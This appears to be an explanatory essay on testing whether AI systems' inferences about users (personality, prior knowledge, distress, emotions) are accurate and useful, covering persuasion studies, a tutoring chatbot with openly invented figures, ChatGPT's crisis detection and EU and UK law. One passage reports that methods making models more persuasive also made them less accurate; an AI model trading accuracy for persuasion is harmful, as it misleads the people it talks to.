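Some of the most favourable results come from research on persuasion. Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, had ChatGPT write messages that matched people's psychological profiles. Across seven sub-studies with 1,788 participants, these messages were significantly more influential than non-personalized ones. This is good evidence that psychological profiles can be useful to advertisers. It would show that advertisers need the profiles only if the non-personalized messages were as good as the best single message for everyone.

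*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) reports debates between GPT-4 and people in which some debaters received sociodemographic information about their opponents. When GPT-4 had this information, it was more persuasive than a human in 64.4% of the debates where the two sides were not equally persuasive. This figure combines the advantage of GPT-4 over a human with the advantage of having the information. Isolating the effect of personalization requires comparing GPT-4 with and without the information.

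Other experiments found little or no benefit. In one, Hackenburg and Margetts had a language model tailor political messages to people's demographics, which did not make the messages more persuasive. In their later *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), they stress that they tested only one model and one way of prompting it, and that they expect other experiments to find an advantage.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) later ran much larger experiments for *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, with 76,977 participants, 19 models and 707 political issues. Additional training made models up to 51% more persuasive and better prompting up to 27%, while personalization had a smaller effect. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

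The findings are compatible if personalization adds some persuasive power and giving everyone better arguments adds more. The effect of personalization may also depend on the profile, since personality might be more useful than demographics for choosing a message. But even a large effect would mainly benefit the persuader.

### Tests with swapped profiles

Swapped controls are still more common in tests of models' outputs than in trials with people. In *Unlocking Latent Personalization in LLMs*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built a system that turns a few examples of a user's past conversations into a profile, a short list of numbers that adjusts how a language model answers. They compared answers based on the user's own profile with answers based on another user's profile or an average of many profiles. They scored the answers from 0 to 1 by how many words they shared with reference answers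 written for that user.

| Profile | From one past example | From eight past examples |
|---|---|---|
| The user's own | 0.416 | 0.416 |
| Average of many users | 0.379 | 0.385 |
| Another user's | 0.337 | 0.308 |

With one example, the user's own profile scores 0.079 higher than another user's profile but only 0.037 higher than the average profile. Reporting only the first comparison would make personalization look about twice as useful. With eight examples, the gap between the user's own profile and another user's grows to 0.108, although the personalized answers are no better than before. The gap grows because the answers based on another user's profile get worse, perhaps because the system has learned more about the wrong person.

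Most of the improvement came from ordinary training on other users' data, without individual profiles. This training raised the original model's score from 0.161 to 0.371, which is 82% of the way to the personalized system's score. The personalized system's remaining advantage is uncertain, because the 95% confidence interval for its score extends about 0.04 either side.

The choice of swap also matters. In *Less Is Personal*, Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) gave a language model records of a user's past behaviour, such as film tags or headlines the user had written. They then measured how much the records raised the probability the model assigned to the user's real next response. The gain in log-likelihood per token (a word or part of a word) was 0.041 with the user's own records and 0.005 when they swapped the whole profile for another user's, which suggests that nearly all of the benefit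 was personal.

But with other people's records on similar topics, the gain was 0.024, so more than half of the benefit came from seeing a relevant example, whoever it belonged to. The tutoring chatbot's builder should therefore swap profiles only between students working on the same topic at about the same level.

Liu and colleagues also found that more personal information can make the output worse. Among the fixed numbers of records they tried, five worked best. With ten, the records did more harm than good in 32% of cases, up from 23%.

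### When the average improves and some groups lose

A personalized system can beat the best uniform policy on average and still make some people worse off. *When Personalization Harms Performance* (Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun, 2022) proposes two checks for every group whose characteristics a system uses. The group should get more accurate predictions from the personalized model than from one that ignores those characteristics, and more accurate predictions than it would get by claiming to belong to another group. These checks apply the uniform and swapped comparisons to each group separately.

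The demonstration of the first check uses a model that screens 1,152 patients for sleep apnoea, which interrupts breathing during sleep. Adding age and sex to the model reduced its overall error rate by one percentage point.

| Patients | Error rate without age and sex | Error rate with age and sex |
|---|---|---|
| Women under 30 | 38.1% | 26.8% |
| Men under 30 | 23.9% | 26.7% |
| Women aged 60 and over | 19.3% | 21.9% |
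| All patients | 20.4% | 19.4% |

The sample included only 49 men under 30 and 123 women aged 60 and over, so the increases amount to about one extra error among the men and three among the women. But in four of the six medical datasets tested, adding group characteristics in a standard way led to a statistically significant loss of accuracy for at least one group.

One cause is that a simple model applies one correction for age and another for sex, and the two together may be wrong for older women. A more flexible model can fix this, but it needs enough data from each group. A simpler remedy is to keep using the generic model for any group that does worse with personalization.

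The second check exposed a problem in a model that predicts deaths among patients with acute kidney injury. For men whose recorded race was neither black nor white, the error rate would have been 5.6 percentage points lower if they had reported a different race. Suriyakumar and colleagues argue that a model should use race only when there is evidence that it improves predictions.

The tutoring chatbot could have a similar problem with second-language students. If it wrongly infers from their short messages that they want short explanations, personalizing could lower their scores while raising the school's average. The builder should recruit enough second-language students to make an informative comparison of the personalized and uniform policies within that group. Checking many small groups without planning to in advance is less useful, because some will appear to do worse with personalization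 by chance.

### Adapting to what a student already knows

Prior knowledge is a much better basis for adapting lessons than learning style. Pashler and colleagues cite, among other evidence, a 1996 study in which McNamara and colleagues gave school students different versions of a science text. Students who knew little about the subject learned more from a version that spelled out how its ideas were connected. Students who knew more understood the subject better after reading a version with gaps, apparently because they had to work out the connections themselves.

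This crossover appeared on questions that required understanding but not on simpler measures such as recall, so a trial that used only the simpler measures could have missed it. It has a plausible explanation. Education researchers have found similar reversals with other kinds of help, which they call the expertise reversal effect. For example, a worked solution can keep a beginner from getting lost but give a more advanced student little to do.

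The tutoring chatbot could start each topic with a five-question quiz. Suppose half of the students pass, and a trial that assigns methods at random produces these invented scores.

| Quiz result | Worked solutions | Problems to solve alone |
|---|---|---|
| Fail | 70 | 60 |
| Pass | 80 | 84 |

Giving worked solutions to students who fail the quiz and problems to students who pass produces an average of 77. Worked solutions for everyone would produce 75, problems for everyone 72, and swapped quiz results 73.5. This time, personalization beats the best uniform policy by 2 points and the swap by 3.5. The advantage already reflects the quiz's mistakes, because the table groups students by their quiz results rather than their true knowledge.

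Prior knowledge is also easier to measure than most traits in a user model. The quiz questions have right answers, so the builder doesn't have to decide whether to believe the student, an observer or another language model. Adding questions will usually make an unreliable quiz more reliable. Because the lesson is meant to change what the student knows, the chatbot should repeat the quiz for each new topic instead of storing "beginner" as a lasting trait.

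## Deciding whether to use, ask about or drop an inferred trait

In the invented trials, adapting lessons to quiz results helped students, but adapting explanations to the inferred score did not, so the builder should use the quiz and stop using the score to set the length of explanations. Many results are less clear-cut, and a system has options between acting on every inference and ignoring the trait. It can act only on high-confidence inferences, ask the user, or offer everyone the same choice.

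| Test results | What to do | Example from the tutoring chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Unreliable | Collect more data, and ask or treat everyone alike in the meantime | Scores from different sessions correlate at only 0.35 |
| Reliable, but tracks something else | Drop the label. If the other thing matters, measure it directly | The score mostly reflects terse typing |
| Valid, but useless for the decision | Use the best uniform policy, perhaps with a choice for everyone | Students with high scores like short explanations but learn more from long ones |
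| Valid and useful | Act when the label is likely enough to be right | Students who fail the quiz learn more from worked solutions |
| Useful on average, but harmful to a group | Keep the uniform policy for that group until a better measure passes the tests | Second-language students get short explanations they don't want |

A trait can fit several rows. It makes sense to start with the top one, because an unreliable score makes all the later results harder to interpret.

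The chatbot in the third row could show long explanations by default, with a button for a shorter version. This respects students' preferences without inferring them. But if most students press the button every time, they will be learning from short explanations again, so the builder should check test results as well as satisfaction.

### How sure the system has to be

Suppose that acting on a correct label leaves the user better off than the default by an amount *b*, and acting on a wrong one leaves them worse off by *h*. If *p* is the probability that the label is right, acting is better on average when *p* × *b* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *h*, which means:

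*p* > *h* / (*b* + *h*)

Some of the chatbot's answers affect only students' time, such as a reminder of what the homework is. Suppose a short answer saves 40 seconds for a student who wants one, while a student who doesn't loses 10 seconds by having to press "more detail". The threshold for giving a short answer is then 10/(40 + 10), or 20%. In the school where 73% of terse writers wanted short answers, only 80 of the other 560 students (14%) did, so the chatbot should give short answers to terse writers and standard ones to everyone else. The inference would make no difference if the threshold were below 14%, because everyone should then get short answers, or above 73%, because nobody should.

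Without the button, a student who needed the missing detail might lose ten minutes (600 seconds). The threshold would then be 600/(40 + 600), or 94%, and even the terse writers should get standard answers. Adding a button is probably much easier than raising the system's accuracy from 73% to 94%.

The formula works only if *p* is a realistic probability. A language model may output 90% confidence for inferences that are right 60% of the time, so the builder has to compare its stated confidence with its accuracy among the product's own users.

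### When a user may be in crisis

The same formula gives a very different threshold when a chatbot suspects that a user is thinking about suicide. If the chatbot asks how the user is and mentions a helpline, a mistake causes some annoyance. If the benefit to a user in danger is 100 times that harm, the threshold is 1/101, or about 1%. Mistakenly calling the emergency services is more harmful, because a visit from the police could be frightening or dangerous. If the benefit of a justified call is only three times the harm of a mistaken one, the threshold is 25%.

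Suppose 0.15% of users are in danger in a given week, and a detector flags 90% of them and 1% of everyone else. Among a million users, it would flag 1,350 of the 1,500 in danger and 9,985 others, so 12% of its flags would be right. That is accurate enough to justify asking the user about it and offering a helpline, but not calling the emergency services.

Waiting for complete validation would also do harm. If one mistaken question counts as one unit of harm, acting on these flags for a week produces 135,000 units of benefit and about 10,000 of harm per million users, so each week of delay forgoes a net benefit of about 125,000 units. Even if the question helps only a tenth as much as the builder hopes, the threshold rises to 9%, and the flags still meet it.

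This argument assumes that asking the question helps. If the question makes people in danger feel rejected and stop talking, even a perfectly accurate detector would not justify asking it. Testing the response is therefore more urgent than perfecting the detector. Researchers can do this by comparing two supportive responses, so that nobody goes without help.

### How ChatGPT handles signs of distress

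OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations that include explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. It also estimates that 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% show possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. At a service with a billion weekly users, 0.15% is 1.5 million people.

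OpenAI warns that these estimates could change materially. The cases are so rare that a detector that wrongly flagged 0.15% of users would produce the same figure even if nobody were in danger. The company also acknowledges that it has to accept some false alarms to catch a useful share of real cases.

OpenAI has also made the opposite mistake. In *Helping people when they need it most*, it said that some content had passed its safeguards, usually because a classifier underestimated how serious the content was, and that it was adjusting the thresholds. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reports that OpenAI then began sending some conversations with signs of acute distress to its reasoning models, which the company said applied safety guidelines more consistently.

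More than 170 clinicians helped with the work described in the 2025 post. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed over 1,800 responses to serious mental health situations and found 39–52% fewer undesirable responses from the new model than from GPT-4o. The reviewers agreed with each other 71–77% of the time about whether a response was desirable.

Chance could account for much of the clinicians' agreement. If two clinicians each approve half of the responses, they will agree 50% of the time by chance, and 74% agreement gives a kappa of 0.48. If each approves 80%, chance agreement is 68%, and the same 74% gives a kappa of only 0.19. The figures also measure agreement about ChatGPT's responses. Testing the detector would require a figure for how often clinicians agree that a user is in distress, which OpenAI did not publish.

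OpenAI has since extended detection across separate conversations. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short factual notes about earlier signs of danger. ChatGPT keeps them for a limited time and uses them only for serious safety concerns, not for general personalization. A temporary note suits a passing state much better than a permanent label such as "suicidal".

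In more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. An average of 4.34 could mean that two-thirds of the summaries scored 4 and the rest 5 or, much more worryingly, that one in six scored 1 and the rest 5. The updates improved the rate of safe responses by 39% in a test of suicide and self-harm scenarios that spanned several conversations. In ordinary chats, users had no meaningful preference between answers with and without the summaries, so the downside for everyone else seems small. These are OpenAI's own tests of whether ChatGPT responds as intended, and they don't measure whether people in distress are better off afterwards.

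### Asking instead of inferring

For many preferences, asking users is simpler and more accurate than inferring them. The table compares four policies for the routine homework answers, using the same 1,000 students and costs as before.

| Policy | Average time saved per answer |
|---|---|
| Standard answers for everyone | 0 seconds |
| Short answers for everyone, with a "more detail" button | 10 seconds |
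| Short answers for terse writers only, with the button | 11.6 seconds |
| Ask each student once | 16 seconds, minus the time taken by the question |

The inference saves only 1.6 seconds more than giving everyone short answers. A question that takes five seconds does better than the inference from the second answer onwards, if students know what they want and don't change their minds. But asking many questions becomes a burden, for example if someone who wants help with one equation has to fill in a fifty-item personality questionnaire.

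People also have reasons to answer some questions dishonestly. A teenager may claim to be an adult to avoid restrictions, and someone who drinks heavily may not want to admit it, but few people have reason to lie about whether they like short answers. Users may not know the answers to other questions. Students can't reliably say which kind of lesson teaches them most, so the builder needs to compare lessons in a trial and use a quiz to measure what students learned.

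Inference may reduce dishonesty by relying on what people do when they aren't trying to describe themselves, but people can still change their behaviour if they know about it. In research that Krzemińska and colleagues review, people who expected a system to analyse their writing stopped responding spontaneously and adjusted how they communicated. Keeping the analysis secret would avoid this, but other work the review cites suggests that people lose trust in a system that personalizes from data they didn't know they were revealing.

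Asking also gives people a chance to refuse. A student who doesn't want to discuss her anxiety can skip a question about it, but she can't easily stop a model from inferring it from her messages. A builder who would be embarrassed to ask a question should be wary of inferring the answer. A suspected crisis is an exception because the user may be in danger and unable to ask for help, though even then the inference should usually lead to a question.

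### Letting users see and correct the profile

A system can combine the two approaches by making an inference and showing it to the user. ChatGPT does this with age. According to OpenAI, users can check in their settings whether the system treats them as under 18, but they can change this only by verifying their age with a selfie or identity document. A preference needs no such proof. If a student says she doesn't want short explanations, the chatbot should accept her answer and not overwrite it with later inferences.

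There is little evidence on how well it works to show people what a system has inferred about them. The study of a dashboard that let people see and change a chatbot's model of them had only 19 participants. Krzemińska and colleagues report in their review that openness about user models affects whether people find a system fair and appropriate, but not always for the better.

The share of users who correct a label is also a poor measure of its accuracy. If 2% of users correct a label but only 10% have seen it, then 20% of those who saw it corrected it. Even 20% may be the wrong error rate, because the people who look may differ from those who don't, and many people accept a flattering description that isn't true of them.

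### The European ban on inferring emotions

In some settings, the law already rules out certain inferences. The European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, according to the Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*.

The European Commission's page *Recital 44* gives two reasons for the Act's position. One is scientific, since the main shortcomings of these systems include "limited reliability, the lack of specificity and the limited generalisability". Barrett and colleagues concentrated on the same three requirements, reliability, specificity and generalisability, in their review of facial expressions. The other reason is that employers and schools have power over the people they monitor.

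The ban covers only inferences from biometric data. The *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, which are not legally binding, list faces, voices and body movements as examples.

| Use | Does the ban apply? |
|---|---|
| A school uses emotion recognition to infer students' interest and attention | Yes |
| Someone chooses to use a language app with emotion recognition outside school | No |
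| A school requires its students to use the same app | Yes |
| A call centre tracks its employees' anger through their voices | Yes, apart from some personal training |
| A call centre tracks its customers' anger in the same way | No |
| An employer tries to detect burnout or depression from biometric data | Yes, because the medical exception doesn't cover it |
| A system detects that a driver is tired | No, because the Act treats fatigue as a physical state |
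| A system infers emotions from written text | No |
| A system infers students' emotions from how they type | Yes |

A school in the EU could not legally use the webcam version of the tutoring chatbot to detect frustration. It could use a version that infers frustration from students' words, even though language models often disagree with writers about what the writers felt. The lack of a ban is therefore not evidence that an inference is accurate.

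*In the name of security (against science)* (Caso, 2025) criticises the EU AI Act for doubting the science of emotion recognition in general and then banning it only in narrow cases. The ban covers workplaces and education partly because of the imbalance of power there. A customer can usually leave more easily than an employee or a pupil, but that doesn't make an inference about the customer any more accurate. Elsewhere, the Act classes emotion recognition as high-risk, which brings stricter requirements, and organisations must tell people when they use it.

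It remains unclear whether the ban covers moods, or tools with another main purpose, such as transcribing meetings. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* raises both questions.

The EU amended the Act in July 2026 but left the emotion ban unchanged. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added bans concerning AI-generated intimate images made without consent and child sexual abuse material. It also postponed the requirements for high-risk systems, which now start in 2027 and 2028, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Two months earlier, the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) had found no immediate need to widen the emotion ban, citing a lack of evidence that the high-risk rules were insufficient. Those rules had not yet come into force, so there was little experience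 to judge them by. The Commission left the question for further consideration.

### Data protection and the accuracy of inferences

Data protection law applies to a much wider range of inferred traits. In Britain, guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) treats an AI system's inference about an identifiable person as personal data (Stevens & Bolton, *ICO issues updated guidance on AI and data protection*). Organisations must keep personal data accurate and take every reasonable step to correct or erase errors (Bird & Bird, *ICO’s third consultation on generative AI*). This duty applies to each person's record, so a system that is right about 95% of users can still hold wrong data about the rest.

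The ICO also expects the system as a whole to be accurate enough. Its guidance *How do we ensure the accuracy of personal information in our profiling tools?* says that profiling need not be 100% accurate, but that organisations should consider how wrong assessments could affect people. The error threshold rests on similar reasoning, although the ICO doesn't set a number. The ICO's *What do we need to know about accuracy and statistical accuracy?* explains that people can also ask an organisation to add information to their record that counters a wrong inference.

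That right is easier to use for a recorded fact, such as age, than for a construct such as conscientiousness. Scholars dispute the legal status of inferences about people. Wachter and Mittelstadt, in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019), argued that data protection law was failing to protect people from the risks of these inferences, and proposed a new "right to reasonable inferences". The Oxford Internet Institute's *A right to reasonable inferences* summarises the standards they want for when it is acceptable to infer something like a person's health or political opinions from their clicks. The standards would set minimum thresholds for testing high-risk inferences before and after release.

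Their proposal would put the burden of proof on the company, which has the data and can run the tests. But it is hard to decide what counts as passing. If the threshold were based on agreement with human labels, for instance, an emotion detector that matched observers' judgments would pass even if it was wrong about what people feel.

Regulators can already act in some cases without a new right. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, Hungary's data protection authority found in 2022 that Budapest Bank had broken the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) by using AI to analyse the emotions of employees and customers, and ordered the bank to stop analysing emotions in recorded voices. The EU is also considering changes to the GDPR, which still had to go through the legislative process in July 2026 (Addleshaw Goddard, 2026).

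### When to test again

Test results apply to a particular system, group of users and decision. When one of these changes, the builder should repeat the checks that the change could affect.

| Change | What to check again |
|---|---|
| New model or reworded prompt | Whether old and new scores agree on stored transcripts, on average and within each group |
| New school, country, language or device | Agreement with the criterion, and how common the trait is |
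| New use for the same score | The error threshold, and whether acting on the score helps |
| Better default version | Whether personalization still beats it |
| Unexpected shift in scores or corrections | Whether users have changed or the measurement has |

The fourth row is easy to overlook. A new model might write explanations so clear that every student learns most from the same one. The score could then be as accurate as before, but there would no longer be a reason to use it.

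To spot unexpected shifts, the builder can track the share of students who get each label. If 40% of one year's 1,000 students get the "short" label, chance alone would usually change that figure by no more than about four percentage points for the next 1,000. A bigger change is a reason to investigate. A steady figure is only mildly reassuring, because the system could give the label to the same number of students but choose the wrong ones.

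After its 2025 work on distress, OpenAI added emotional reliance and non-suicidal mental health emergencies to the standard safety tests for future models. It also warned that its measurements might not be comparable over time, because its tools keep changing. A builder can reduce that problem by running a fixed set of test cases alongside each new version of the tests. If a new model does worse on the fixed cases, changes to the tests can't explain the drop.
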